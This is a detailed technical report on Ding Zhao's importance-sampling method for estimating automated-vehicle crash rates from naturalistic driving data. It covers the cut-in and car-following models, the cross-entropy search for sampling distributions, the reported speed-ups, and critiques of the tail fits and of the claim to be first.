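# Accelerated evaluation of automated vehicles: Ding Zhao's importance-sampling method for estimating crash rates

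## Why is it so hard to measure how often an automated vehicle will crash?

Accelerated evaluation is a method for estimating how often an automated vehicle would crash in ordinary traffic without driving the millions of miles that a direct count would take. Engineers simulate the vehicle among human drivers who behave dangerously far more often than real drivers do, then mathematically correct the results to reflect ordinary roads. Ding Zhao developed the method with several colleagues at the University of Michigan in the mid-2010s, and the fullest account is Zhao's dissertation, *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2016).

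Crash rates are hard to measure because crashes are rare. In 2013, vehicles in the United States travelled 2.99 trillion miles and had 5.7 million police-reported crashes and 30,057 fatal ones. That is one police-reported crash per 530,000 miles or so, and one fatal crash per 99 million miles or so. At 14,012 miles a year, an average licensed driver would have a police-reported crash about once every 38 years and a fatal one about once every 7,000 years. An automated vehicle that is safer than human drivers will crash even less often, so its testers will have to wait longer to observe a crash.

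### The older ways of testing

Zhao sorts the existing approaches into four groups. The most realistic is the road trial, or naturalistic field operational test, in which people drive instrumented vehicles on public roads for months or years. Its results apply directly to real-world safety, but it is slow, and Zhao cites an estimate that no such trial costs less than $10 million. By December 2015, Google's driverless cars had logged nearly 1.3 million miles. Average human drivers would have two or three police-reported crashes over that distance, which is too few to show whether a new vehicle crashes more or less often than they do.

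Regulators and safety-rating bodies mostly use a test matrix, a fixed list of scenarios that every vehicle must go through. The European New Car Assessment Programme, for instance, tests emergency braking behind a car that is stopped, moving slowly or braking steadily. Zhao grants that such tests are quick and repeatable, but manufacturers know them in advance and can tune the software to pass. He borrows a comparison with pupils who have already seen the exam questions and do well whether or not they have learned the material. The scenarios also come mainly from databases of crashes that human drivers caused, and an automated vehicle may fail in other ways.

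In a worst-case search, engineers write the vehicle and its controller as equations and look for the most harmful inputs, such as the steering sequence that brings a truck closest to rolling over. This finds weaknesses but does not show how likely they are to occur, so a manoeuvre that drivers meet every week can look as bad as one they will never meet. The search also becomes slow, or fails, when the controller is a black box or has millions of lines of code.

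Crude Monte Carlo simulation, the last of the four methods, draws traffic situations at random with the frequency they have on real roads and counts how often a crash follows. It keeps the realism of the road trial and costs less, but the computer spends nearly all its time simulating driving in which nothing happens. If the test includes a human driver or real hardware, the simulation also has to run in real time.

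### The people and the data

Huei Peng, a professor of mechanical engineering, supervised the dissertation. Henry Lam, from Michigan's industrial and operations engineering department, and David LeBlanc, of the university's Transportation Research Institute, sat on the committee. All three co-wrote the two papers that contain the main results. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) covers cars that cut in, and *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2016) covers a lead car that keeps changing speed.

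The simulations model human drivers using data from two Michigan road trials. The Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems trial of 2010–2011 tested crash warnings on cars and heavy trucks. Its 108 car drivers, in three age groups between 20 and 70, each drove an instrumented sedan for about six weeks. Together they covered about 213,000 miles.

The much larger Safety Pilot Model Deployment set out to demonstrate radio-connected vehicles in Ann Arbor, and by April 2015 its 2,842 vehicles had logged 34.9 million miles. Only 98 sedans in the programme carried the recording equipment and the Mobileye sensor needed to measure the gap to another car and the position of the lane markings. The models of cutting in and car-following are based on about 1.3 million miles, under 4% of the total. The gap measurements have errors of around 5% at 45 metres and 10% at 90 metres. Those 1.3 million miles provide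 plenty of data on how people ordinarily change lanes or brake. At average rates, though, they would include only two or three police-reported crashes, so the models have to extrapolate from the extremes of normal behaviour to dangerous behaviour.

### A first attempt without a correction

The dissertation's second chapter describes an early version that simulated dangerous drivers but had no way to correct for them. It places an automated car between two human drivers in a single lane. Zhao fitted a model of the lead driver to 1.5 million data points from the Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems trial. The model gives the probability of each possible acceleration 0.3 seconds later, based on the car's current speed and acceleration. Accelerations near zero are the most probable because people mostly cruise. Zhao deleted the most probable 99.5% and sampled from the rest, which made the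 lead car brake and accelerate more often and more harshly. For the trailing driver, Zhao used an existing Michigan model that includes limited perception, delayed reactions and periods of distraction.

Zhao simulated two designs of automated car. Both had adaptive cruise control, which holds a set time gap to the car ahead, and automatic emergency braking, which he approximated from reconstructions of two production cars. Zhao defines "automated vehicles" as levels 3 to 5 on the industry's six-level scale, where the system monitors the road without human help, but the vehicle in his simulations only regulates its own speed. The design with the more aggressive braking travelled farther between frontal crashes. The two designs were hit from behind at similar rates, because emergency braking was active in only 2.5% of those crashes for one design and 4.0% for the other. Inattentive drivers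 behind the car accounted for most of the rest.

To estimate how much danger the deletion added, Zhao removed the automated car and ran the trailing human driver directly behind the altered lead driver. The pair crashed once every 6.98 miles. Real traffic in 2013 had one police-reported rear-end crash per 817,000 miles. Zhao halved that distance to 408,500 miles because about half of all accidents go unreported. The pair therefore crashed roughly 58,500 times as often as drivers in real traffic.

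That multiplier applies to a pair of human drivers. An automated car may handle a lead car's violent braking far better than a distracted person would, but do no better in some gentler situation, so we can't expect to get its real crash rate by dividing its simulated rate by 58,500. The multiplier also comes from comparing a simplified simulation with a national statistic, so the simplifications may account for some of it. Zhao accepted that the approach gave only a relative score between designs. In the car-following paper, Zhao and colleagues described it as "not yet able to rigorously estimate the crash rate" of a new vehicle.

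### How many simulations a direct count needs

To do better, Zhao began from the statistics of crude Monte Carlo. Let γ be the probability that a random traffic encounter ends in the event of interest, such as a crash. The tester runs n simulations, scores each one 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and takes the average as the estimate of γ. A single score has variance γ(1 − γ), so the average of n independent scores has variance γ(1 − γ)/n. When n is large the average follows a normal distribution around γ, and its confidence interval extends on either side by

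z √(γ(1 − γ)/n)

where z depends on the confidence level and equals 1.28 for 80%. For a rare event this half-width means little until one compares it with γ itself. An error of one in a thousand is harmless when γ is a half and useless when γ is one in a million. Dividing by γ gives the relative half-width, and requiring that to be no larger than some limit β gives the number of simulations:

n ≥ (z²/β²) × (1 − γ)/γ

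As γ shrinks towards zero, n grows without limit. The Michigan studies stop at a relative half-width of 0.2 with 80% confidence, for which z²/β² is about 41. The formula therefore requires enough simulations to produce about 41 events on average (nγ ≈ 41), however rare the event is. For an event with a probability of one in a million, that takes 41 million simulations. *Verifying Safety of Safety Critical Systems With Rare Events via Optimistic Optimization* puts the probability of a severe accident at roughly one in a million or less.

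By the same rule, a vehicle exactly as safe as the average American driver would have to drive about 22 million miles on the road to accumulate 41 police-reported crashes, and about 4 billion miles to accumulate 41 fatal ones. That standard is loose, and a tester who wanted 95% confidence and a margin of 10% would have to wait for about 384 crashes.

### Sampling danger and weighting it back

Importance sampling reduces the wait. Statisticians had used it for rare events in fields such as finance, insurance and telecommunications long before Zhao took it up. Write f(x) for the probability density of a traffic scenario x in ordinary driving. Instead of drawing scenarios from f, the tester draws them from a sampling distribution f*(x), which makes the event more common, and multiplies each result by the likelihood ratio

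L(x) = f(x)/f*(x)

If the altered traffic produces a certain kind of cut-in a thousand times as often as real traffic does, each crash that follows from it counts as a thousandth of a crash. The correction is exact on average. With I(x) equal to 1 when scenario x produces the event and 0 otherwise,

γ = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx = ∫ I(x) L(x) f*(x) dx

The right-hand side is the average of I(x)L(x) over scenarios drawn from f*, so the estimate is

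γ̂ = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) L(xᵢ)

The weights adjust the simulated crash rate to what it would be under the traffic model f. If f understates how often people cut in dangerously, the estimate will be too low by a corresponding amount, and running more simulations won't reveal the error.

The derivation holds only if f* gives some density to every scenario that can both occur in ordinary traffic and produce the event. Weighting cannot correct for a scenario that is never drawn. Zhao's early version violates this condition because it deletes ordinary cruising altogether. A crash that begins with a few seconds of steady driving can happen on the road, but the truncated model can never generate it.

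Repeating the earlier calculation with weighted scores gives the new sample size, in which E* stands for the average over draws from f*:

n ≥ (z²/β²) × (E*[I(x) L(x)²]/γ² − 1)

If f* equals f, this reduces to the crude formula. Choosing f* so that the average of I(x)L(x)² is close to γ² reduces the number of draws needed. The average is close to γ² when nearly every draw produces the event and those draws have similar weights.

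A small example makes the size of the saving plain. Suppose x follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that f(x) = e⁻ˣ, and the event is a value above 10. Its probability is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, and at the Michigan standard crude Monte Carlo needs about 904,000 draws. Now draw instead from an exponential distribution with mean 10. About 37% of the draws exceed 10, and each counts with the weight

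L(x) = 10e^(−0.9x)

which is about 0.0012 for a draw of exactly 10 and about 0.000014 for a draw of 15. The average of I(x)L(x)² comes to (10/1.9)e⁻¹⁹. Dividing by γ² = e⁻²⁰ gives 14.3, and subtracting 1 and multiplying by 41 leaves about 546 draws. The estimate has the same precision as before for roughly one 1,650th of the work.

The number of draws needed depends on the choice of f*. With a mean of 2, the same precision takes about 8,100 draws because values above 10 are still uncommon. With a mean of 100, it takes about 2,200 because most draws land so far out that their weights are negligible. A poor choice of mean only increases the number of draws, but breaking the condition on zero density biases the estimate. A sampling distribution that stopped at 12 would miss every value beyond it, so the estimate would settle 13.5% too low, with a confidence interval that looked sound. Finding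 a good f* is much of the work for traffic, where a scenario has several variables and nobody knows γ beforehand.

### Was it the first use on automated vehicles?

The dissertation states that its research "first applies this technique to AV evaluation". In the lane-change paper, Zhao and colleagues more carefully write that, to the best of their knowledge, they are the first to use importance sampling together with the cross-entropy method to create test scenarios for evaluating automated vehicles' safety and to calculate social benefits. The cross-entropy method searches iteratively for a good sampling distribution.

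Work done a decade earlier at Delft University of Technology and the Dutch research organisation TNO undercuts the broader statement. Gietelink, De Schutter and Verhaegen (2005), in *Probabilistic approach for validation of advanced driver assistance systems*, simulated a car whose adaptive cruise control could brake at no more than 2.5 m/s². If the car ahead braked harder than about 3 m/s², the driver had to step in to prevent a collision. They drew the lead car's acceleration from a normal distribution and found that the system succeeded in 97.75% of cases. Then they drew it from a distribution weighted towards hard braking, corrected each result by the ratio of the two densities, and got the same 97.75% with a variance 3.5 times smaller. Zhao uses the same estimator, and they too required a sampling density that never falls to zero. The gain was small because failures were not rare. They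 occurred in more than 2% of cases, a rate that crude sampling can estimate well enough.

This work appeared in several publications. *A probabilistic approach for validation of advanced driver assistance systems*, a Delft conference paper of November 2004, already contains the estimator, but no worked example of it. In *Adaptive importance sampling for probabilistic validation of advanced driver assistance systems*, Gietelink, De Schutter and Verhaegen (2006) used the results of each round of simulations to re-estimate the sampling distribution for the next, which is broadly similar to the search that the Michigan group later used. Gietelink's doctoral thesis, *Design and Validation of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2007), has sections on both techniques. The work seems to have attracted little notice. Delft's research portal lists three citations for the 2006 paper.

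Classing adaptive cruise control as driver assistance rather than automation would be a weak defence of the dissertation's claim, because it would also disqualify the Michigan studies. Zhao's own test vehicle is adaptive cruise control with emergency braking added. The narrower claim in the lane-change paper is easier to defend. The Delft group used simplified distributions for the other car's behaviour, and in 2005 they listed building a reliable distribution from empirical data as future work. The Michigan group had the recorded driving to build one, and applied the method to crashes far rarer than the failures in the Delft example.

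## How does the method estimate crashes when another car cuts in?

The Michigan group first applied importance sampling to cut-ins, in which a slower car moves into the lane just ahead of the test vehicle. In their lane-change paper, Zhao and colleagues cite between 240,000 and 610,000 reported lane-change crashes a year in the United States, with 60,000 injuries. They found few published procedures for testing automated vehicles in these situations.

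### A model of cut-ins

The instrumented Safety Pilot cars recorded 403,581 lane changes in which another vehicle moved in ahead, with both vehicles travelling at 2 to 40 m/s and a gap of 0.1 to 75 metres between them. In more than half of these the gap was not closing, so the new lead car posed no threat as long as it kept its speed. The researchers built their model from the other 173,600 or so. (The dissertation gives the count as both 173,692 and 173,592.)

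The model describes each cut-in by the other car's speed, the range and the time to collision at the moment that car's centre line crosses the lane marking. It uses the reciprocals of the range and the time to collision. A dangerous cut-in has a small range and a short time to collision, so its reciprocals are large and it falls in the upper tail of the distribution.

The simulation draws the other car's speed straight from the recorded speeds, which form one cluster for local roads and another for highways. It then holds that speed constant, so the other driver never brakes after cutting in. For inverse range, the researchers had software compare 17 types of curve and chose a Pareto distribution, whose tail falls away slowly:

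f(x) = (1/σ) (1 + k(x − μ)/σ)^(−1 − 1/k)

Here k sets the shape of the curve, σ its scale and μ its starting point. For inverse time to collision they chose an exponential distribution:

f(x) = (1/λ) e^(−x/λ)

The mean λ falls as the other car's speed rises. Exponential and Pareto curves fitted these data almost equally well, within 0.23% on the criterion used, and Zhao's team chose the exponential for simplicity. The choice matters more than that small difference suggests, because two curves can give similar probabilities for ordinary cut-ins but different probabilities for very dangerous ones.

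In the recordings, range hardly depended on the speed of the car cutting in, and at a given speed, time to collision hardly depended on range. The simulation therefore draws range and time to collision independently, then calculates the test vehicle's speed from them and the other car's speed. For example, if a car travelling at 20 m/s cuts in 10 metres ahead with a time to collision of 2 seconds, the gap is closing at 5 m/s, so the test vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s.

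### The test vehicle and the three events

The test vehicle has adaptive cruise control that is set to keep a two-second gap to the car ahead and can brake at up to 5 m/s². Emergency braking takes over when the time to collision falls below a threshold that varies with speed. Deceleration then increases by 16 m/s² each second, taking a little over 0.6 seconds to reach the target of 10 m/s². Zhao and colleagues modeled this system on a 2011 Volvo V60, using an analysis based on track tests, owner's manuals and videos. They caution that the model is not necessarily a good representation of the production system, so the estimated crash rates apply only to the simulated vehicle.

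Each simulation begins at the cut-in and lasts a short time. A conflict occurs if the test vehicle comes within 30 feet of the other car's rear bumper, and a crash occurs if that distance reaches zero. If a driver cuts in with less than 30 feet of room, a conflict occurs immediately, whatever the test vehicle does.

Injury is a matter of probability. An injury model by Kusano and Gabler gives the chance of a moderate-to-fatal injury from Δv, the difference in speed at impact in km/h:

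P(injury) = 1/(1 + e^(6.69 − 0.1Δv))

The injury probability is about 2% at 30 km/h and 16% at 50 km/h. Each simulated crash adds its injury probability, multiplied by its likelihood ratio, to the estimate.

### Finding a sampling distribution

For any event there is an ideal sampling distribution. It contains only the scenarios that produce the event, in the same proportions as in ordinary traffic:

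f_zv(x) = f(x)/γ if x produces the event, and 0 otherwise

If the event is a crash, every draw from this distribution ends in one and has the same weight, f(x)/f_zv(x) = γ, so a single simulation gives the exact answer. Statisticians call it the zero-variance distribution because the estimate never varies. Testers can't use it directly because they would need to know beforehand which scenarios end in a crash, as well as γ, the probability they are trying to find.

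The cross-entropy method looks for the closest match to this ideal within a family of simpler distributions f_ϑ, where ϑ stands for the adjustable parameters. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

D = ∫ f_zv(x) log[f_zv(x)/f_ϑ(x)] dx

Only the denominator depends on ϑ, so minimising D is the same as maximising

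∫ f_zv(x) log f_ϑ(x) dx = (1/γ) ∫ I(x) f(x) log f_ϑ(x) dx

The unknown γ is now a constant multiplier, so it does not affect where the maximum lies. The tester can estimate the remaining integral by importance sampling, using the best sampling distribution found so far.

In the lane-change study, the family consists of exponential curves for both inverse range and inverse time to collision. If the starting curve has mean λ, the sampling curve has mean λ − ϑ, and a negative ϑ makes dangerous values more common. The best ϑ after a batch of N simulations is

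ϑ_new = Σ L(xⱼ) I(xⱼ) (λ − yⱼ) / Σ L(xⱼ) I(xⱼ)

where yⱼ is the inverse range or inverse time to collision in simulation j. In words, the tester keeps only the simulations that produced the event, takes the weighted average of y among them, and makes that average the mean of the next sampling curve. The group used exponential curves even for inverse range, which follows a Pareto distribution in the traffic model, because they lead to this simple formula. The weights correct for the mismatch. An exponential tail is thinner than a Pareto tail, however, so extremely close cut-ins may come up seldom and carry large weights when they do.

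In the earlier example, the variable is exponential with mean 1 and the event is a value above 10. Values above 10 average 11, so the cross-entropy method chooses a sampling mean of 11. This requires about 546 draws, the same as the mean of 10 used before. The method cannot reduce the number to one because the ideal distribution is zero below 10, and no exponential distribution is zero there.

Starting the search is harder, because a batch of 500 draws with mean 1 would almost certainly contain no value above 10, so the update formula would become zero divided by zero. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models*, suggest starting with a more common event and making it rarer each round. In the example, the tester could first look for values above 3. About 25 of the 500 draws would qualify, and the update would move the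 mean to about 4. About 8% of draws would then exceed 10, enough for the next update to move the mean to about 11. For cut-ins, Huang and colleagues began by counting near misses as crashes and tightened the definition until only collisions counted.

### How much faster is it?

Zhao ran the search separately for low, medium and high speeds. For conflicts, the search mainly changed the sampling distribution of range. It raised the mean inverse range by about 0.12 m⁻¹, the reciprocal of a gap of about 8 metres, just inside the 30-foot limit. For crashes, it mainly changed the distribution of time to collision, which determines whether the emergency braking has time to work.

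Zhao then ran crude and accelerated simulations until both met the usual standard of precision. The two methods converged on the same rates, which confirms that the weighting works.

| Event | Crude simulations | Accelerated simulations | Gain from importance sampling | Gain from skipping miles | Published speed-up in miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 5,900 | 364 | 16 | 170 | 2,770 |
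| Crash | 6.13 million | 57,700 | 106 | 110 | 11,700 |
| Injury | 6.12 million | 36,300 | 169 | 110 | 18,600 |

The published speed-ups combine two reductions, one in the number of simulations and one in the distance driven in each. Zhao names both but reports only their product, so this report calculates the two columns of gains from the dissertation's figures. In the recorded driving, a closing cut-in happened once every 7.64 miles. The comparison therefore counts 7.64 miles for every crude Monte Carlo simulation, or 47.1 million miles for the crash estimate. For the accelerated tests, it counts only the distance driven during the cut-ins. The 57,700 accelerated crash simulations covered 4,020 miles, or about 0.07 miles each, which is about 110 times shorter than 7.64 miles. Conflict simulations were shorter still because they stopped as soon as the gap fell below 30 feet.

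Simulating only cut-ins gives the saving in miles without importance sampling. The full speed-up of 11,700 is a fair comparison with driving on the road until enough cut-ins have happened. Compared with an ordinary simulation of the same cut-ins, the speed-up for crashes is 106.

Finding a sampling distribution also takes simulations. For conflicts, Zhao ran 100 simulations in each round and used the parameters from the tenth. Counting those 1,000 or so simulations along with the 364 in the final estimate lowers the gain from 16 to about 4 at best. For crashes, each round took 500 simulations, which adds little to the 57,700 in the final estimate.

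Both papers explain the larger speed-ups for crashes and injuries by saying that importance sampling helps more when events are rarer. This fits the difference between conflicts and crashes, but it does not explain why the speed-up was larger for injuries than for crashes. Crude Monte Carlo needed almost the same number of simulations for both, because every crash contributes something to the injury estimate. Just as many simulations are therefore useful for estimating injuries as for crashes.

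The crude total of 6.13 million simulations also gives a rough crash rate. The sample-size formula converts that total to a crash probability of about 6.7 in a million, or one crash per 150,000 closing cut-ins. At 7.64 miles per cut-in, that is about one such crash every 1.1 million miles.

### When acceleration makes the test slower

Before using the cross-entropy method, Zhao tuned a sampling distribution by hand for crashes. It worked reasonably well, needing 114,000 simulations for the crash rate and 74,100 for the injury rate, about twice as many as the cross-entropy method later needed. But when he used the same distribution to estimate conflicts, the estimate had still not reached the required precision after 100,000 simulations, while crude Monte Carlo reached it in 5,900.

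The hand-tuned distribution produced conflicts more often than ordinary traffic does. But it concentrated on cut-ins far more extreme than a typical conflict, and many of these had weights much smaller than the conflict rate. The estimate depended heavily on a minority of milder cut-ins with large weights, so it varied widely between sets of simulations.

The exponential example shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose the event is now a value above 1, which has a probability of about 37%. Crude Monte Carlo needs about 71 draws. The sampling distribution with mean 10, which worked well for values above 10, needs about 198. About 90% of its draws exceed 1, but most are far above 1 and carry almost no weight in the estimate. The 16% that fall between 1 and 3 account for 86% of the estimate. A new cross-entropy search would give a mean of 2, which needs only about 49 draws.

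A tester therefore needs a new search for each event, and may need another when the vehicle's software changes. For conflicts, the new search reduced the number of simulations needed for the final estimate to the 364 in the table.

### Are the fitted curves right about rare cut-ins?

The estimated crash rate depends on the far tails of the fitted curves, where there is little recorded data. At 6.7 crashes per million cut-ins, replaying all of the roughly 173,600 recorded cut-ins would produce about one crash.

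Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2016) raised this problem themselves in *Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in the Frontal Cut-in Scenario*. Ordinary driving supplies most of the data and so dominates the fit, which they say "may induce large errors" in the tail. They divided the data into sections and fitted each one separately, an approach they call a piecewise mixture model. They modeled inverse range with three exponential pieces, and inverse time to collision with a mixture of two normal curves for common values and an exponential for the tail. As a result, the many ordinary cut-ins no longer determined the shape of the tail, where the dangerous ones lie.

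The sampling distribution can also be piecewise, which lets the search adjust each section separately. Over ten repetitions, the final estimate needed an average of 7,840 simulations with a piecewise distribution and 12,320 with a single curve. Huang and colleagues calculated that crude Monte Carlo would need 55 million. The search again took more simulations than the final estimate, about 24,000 for the piecewise version and 30,000 for the single curve, according to the longer 2017 paper. With the search included, the piecewise method needs about 1,700 times fewer simulations than crude Monte Carlo, rather than about 7,000 times fewer.

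The two sampling distributions gave similar crash rates, so comparing them measures efficiency and cannot show whether the new tail is more accurate. Huang and colleagues estimated the crash probability at 7.4 in ten million per lane change, about a ninth of the figure implied by the earlier study. The new curves may not be the only reason for the difference, since the vehicle settings may also have changed. The 80% confidence interval of 7.0 to 7.8 in ten million does not account for any error in the curves.

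The method also makes the simplification of drawing range and time to collision independently, which cannot be exactly right. Both cars travel between 2 and 40 m/s, so the gap can close at no more than 38 m/s. A car 60 metres ahead therefore cannot have a time to collision below about 1.6 seconds, while a car 5 metres ahead can. Huang, Lam and Zhao (2017), in *An Accelerated Testing Approach for Automated Vehicles with Background Traffic*, replaced the separate curves with a joint distribution, a mixture of multivariate normal distributions that can represent how the variables vary together.

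Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *A Versatile Approach to Evaluating and Testing Automated Vehicles*, kept this kind of traffic model but built the sampling distribution differently. They first ran 20,000 simulations spread over a grid of speeds, closing speeds and inverse ranges. They then used the results to train a kernel-based classifier, which can draw curved boundaries, to identify the combinations that led to a crash. Finally, they shifted each normal component towards the most probable point in the dangerous region. To get a 95% confidence interval with a relative half-width of 0.4, they needed about 200,000 further simulations, compared with an estimated 12 billion for crude Monte Carlo.

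That is a 60,000-fold speed-up. But the 12 billion implies a crash probability of about two in a billion, hundreds of times lower than the piecewise estimate. Differences in the simulated vehicle or the set of lane changes may explain some of that gap. The normal distribution could also contribute, because its tail is much thinner than an exponential or Pareto tail. A thinner tail makes crashes rarer in the model, which makes the speed-up look larger whether or not real drivers behave that way.

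Xu, Zou and Sun (2018), of Tongji University in Shanghai, compared the fitted model with recorded traffic in *Accelerated testing for automated vehicles safety evaluation in cut-in scenarios*. They fitted the same types of curve to 32,104 cut-ins from more than 500,000 kilometres of driving in the city. They used the Michigan test vehicle but replaced the cross-entropy search with a genetic algorithm, which tries many parameter values and keeps improving on the best. Their method needed an average of 286 simulations to estimate the conflict rate, compared with 435 for the method of Zhao and colleagues and 10,391 without acceleration.

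Crude Monte Carlo and the Michigan method agreed on the conflict rate, as they should when both use the same fitted curves. But their estimates differed from the rate that Xu and colleagues calculated from the recorded cut-ins. Xu and colleagues therefore added a correction based on the difference between each fitted curve's mean and the mean of the data, with two coefficients calibrated on part of the recordings. They report that this made the result 23% more accurate.

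Xu and colleagues tested the correction only on conflicts, reasoning that the analysis of crashes and injuries would be similar. But crashes depend on the tail of the curve, which can be wrong even when the mean is right. Calibration would also be much harder, because at the crash probability implied by the first Michigan study, their 32,104 recorded cut-ins would produce about 0.2 crashes, too few to give a crash rate.

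## How does it handle a lead car that keeps changing speed?

In the cut-in study, the simulation draws the other driver's behaviour once, as the car crosses the lane marking. When the test vehicle follows a lead car, danger builds up over many seconds as the lead driver speeds up and slows down and the test vehicle responds. The simulation has to draw a new acceleration for the lead car at every time step, and each one depends on the one before, so a useful sampling distribution must alter more than a hundred draws in a way that leads to a crash.

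### A model of the lead driver

Zhao and colleagues extracted 163,332 stretches of car-following from the Safety Pilot recordings. Each lasted more than 50 seconds, with no lane changes by either car and nobody cutting in between them. The researchers worked out the lead car's speed from the recording car's speed and the rate at which the gap was changing, then calculated its acceleration and smoothed the result. They fitted a simple rule to these data:

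a(k+1) = h₀ + h₁a(k) + h₂v(k) + noise

Here a(k) and v(k) are the lead car's acceleration and speed at step k, and each step lasts 0.3 seconds. The fitted h₁ is 0.85, so about 85% of the current acceleration carries over to the next step. The other two constants are small and gently pull the car's speed towards about 24 m/s (54 mph). The noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation σ of 0.39 m/s². Because acceleration carries over, a single noise value of that size eventually changes the car's speed by about 0.8 m/s.

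Unlike the test vehicle in the cut-in study, this one has no separate emergency braking, so one control rule handles both ordinary driving and emergencies. The rule sets the driving or braking force from the error in the gap, that error accumulated over time, and the closing speed. Both cars start at 20 m/s, with the test vehicle 40 metres behind, a two-second gap. The response is fairly gentle. With the published settings, closing on the lead car at 10 m/s adds only about 5 m/s² of braking.

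Both the driver model and the control rule are linear, so Zhao could combine them into one system:

X(k+1) = A X(k) + B u(k)

X holds the lead car's acceleration, the two speeds, the test vehicle's force and the gap. The input u(k) is the noise plus a small constant, and its mean is μ. The matrix A contains the settings of the test vehicle's controller.

### Steering the simulation towards a crash

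The first step is to pick a time step k* and find the most probable way for a crash to happen then. The values of u are independent and normal, so the probability density of a whole sequence is proportional to

exp(−Σ (u(k) − μ)² / 2σ²)

The most probable sequence is therefore the one with the smallest sum of squares, Σ(u(k) − μ)², among those that bring the gap to zero at step k*. Zhao also kept speeds and accelerations within physical limits, and each u(k) between −1.2 and 1.2 m/s², about three standard deviations either side of zero. Minimising a sum of squares under linear limits is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. For conflicts, the gap only has to fall to 30 feet.

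The search looks for the most probable crash because very unlikely ones add almost nothing to the crash rate. A crash that requires absurd driving from the lead car may be easy to simulate, but it is very rare in the traffic model.

When the gap is the only limit that matters, the solution shifts each value of u in proportion to that value's effect on the gap at step k*. The lead car closes the gap directly by braking just before k*. Speeding up much earlier can also close it, because the test vehicle accelerates to catch up and then overshoots.

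The second step turns this sequence, u*, into a sampling distribution. Zhao shifted the mean of the noise at each step by

b(k) = u*(k) − μ

and left its standard deviation unchanged. The lead car now tends to follow the dangerous sequence, with the usual random variation around it. Some runs crash earlier than planned, some later and some not at all. Every sequence that was possible before is still possible, so the condition for an unbiased estimate holds.

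A single target time would favour crashes at that moment, but real crashes can happen at any time. The third step is therefore to choose the target time k* at random before each run, with equal probability for every time step from the earliest physically possible crash to time step 119. Zhao solved the quadratic program for each of these times in advance.

The last step is the weighting. A run aimed at a crash at step 60 could also have arisen while aiming at step 61, so the likelihood ratio divides by the average density over all the possible targets:

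L = f(a) / [(1/m) Σ f*(a | k*)]

Here a is the lead car's whole sequence of accelerations, m is the number of target times, and the sum is over all of them. The averaging also prevents some very large weights. If a run aimed at step 100 crashes at step 40, its density under the step-100 plan may be tiny, but the step-40 plan still contributes to the average.

### Results

Zhao first tried a cruder method, replacing the normally distributed noise with uniform noise that extended three standard deviations either side of the usual mean. The lead car's acceleration varied more widely, but the changes mostly cancelled out and had little effect on its speed. A million simulations did not produce a usable estimate of the crash rate.

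This happens because each step has its own likelihood ratio, and the weight of a run is the product of all of them. Over 118 steps, a typical weight under the uniform noise is around 10⁻³², while the average squared weight is around 10²⁷. Almost every run adds almost nothing to the estimate, which depends on a few runs that will probably never come up. The uniform noise also biases the estimate because it never goes beyond three standard deviations, while about 27% of ordinary runs of that length contain at least one value outside that limit.

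The shifted noise worked far better. Zhao ran crude and accelerated simulations to the usual precision, and they again converged on the same rates.

| Event | Crude simulations | Accelerated simulations | Speed-up in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 430 million | 3,840 | 112,000 |
| Injury | 420 million | 3,100 | 135,000 |
| Conflict | 1.07 million | 3,260 | 328 |

These speed-ups count only simulations, so the figure to compare with 112,000 is the 106 for cut-in crashes, not the 11,700 that also included skipped miles. The speed-up is larger here partly because crashes are rarer. By the sample-size formula, about one run in 10 million ends in a crash, compared with one cut-in in 150,000. The method also needed about one-fifteenth as many accelerated simulations as the cut-in study, and none to find the sampling distribution. The accelerated totals are similar for all three events,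 so the speed-up is much smaller for conflicts mainly because crude Monte Carlo can already estimate them fairly quickly.

The crash rate per mile is harder to determine because the duration is unclear. At 0.3 seconds each, 119 steps last about 36 seconds, but Zhao's list of settings also gives a duration of 114 seconds. At 20 m/s, the rate would be roughly one crash per 5 million miles for the shorter duration and one per 15 million for the longer.

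The accelerated runs also revealed a pattern in how crashes happen. The lead car speeds up and the gap widens. The test vehicle accelerates to close it and overshoots, just as the lead car brakes hard from high speed. Zhao saw this often in the simulations but found no such manoeuvre in the Euro NCAP tests or ISO standards of the time, and suggested that regulators might consider adding some such manoeuvres to certification. The sequence is dangerous for this controller because it overshoots and brakes gently. A vehicle with a different controller may have other weaknesses.

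### What if the controller is secret?

The quadratic program uses the matrix A, so the tester has to know the test vehicle's control equations. A manufacturer may not want to disclose them, and a vehicle controlled by a neural network has no such matrix. The cross-entropy search for cut-ins avoided this problem because it needed only the outcome of each simulation.

A tester could put an approximate controller into the quadratic program and still run the real one in the simulation. The crash-rate estimate would still be unbiased, because the likelihood ratio depends only on the lead car's accelerations. But if the approximation were poor, the shifted noise would produce the wrong manoeuvres, and the test might need as many runs as crude Monte Carlo or more.

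A complex controller could also fail in several unrelated ways. Runs aimed at one kind of crash would seldom produce the others, so the estimate could settle too low for a long time and then jump when a rare, heavily weighted crash appeared. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the current Michigan test in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. The test treats the vehicle as a black box and substitutes a model of human driving for it when choosing dangerous manoeuvres.

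### How much depends on the driver model?

Agreement with crude Monte Carlo confirms the weighting but not the driver model, as with cut-ins. Zhao tested how much the model matters by varying σ, the standard deviation of the noise, by up to 10% in either direction. (The dissertation gives the range as ±10 without a unit, but only a percentage makes sense when σ is 0.39.) A larger σ represents a driver who changes speed more abruptly. The crash rate rose exponentially with σ, and Zhao concluded that an accurate model of human behaviour is crucial for judging an automated vehicle's effect on safety.

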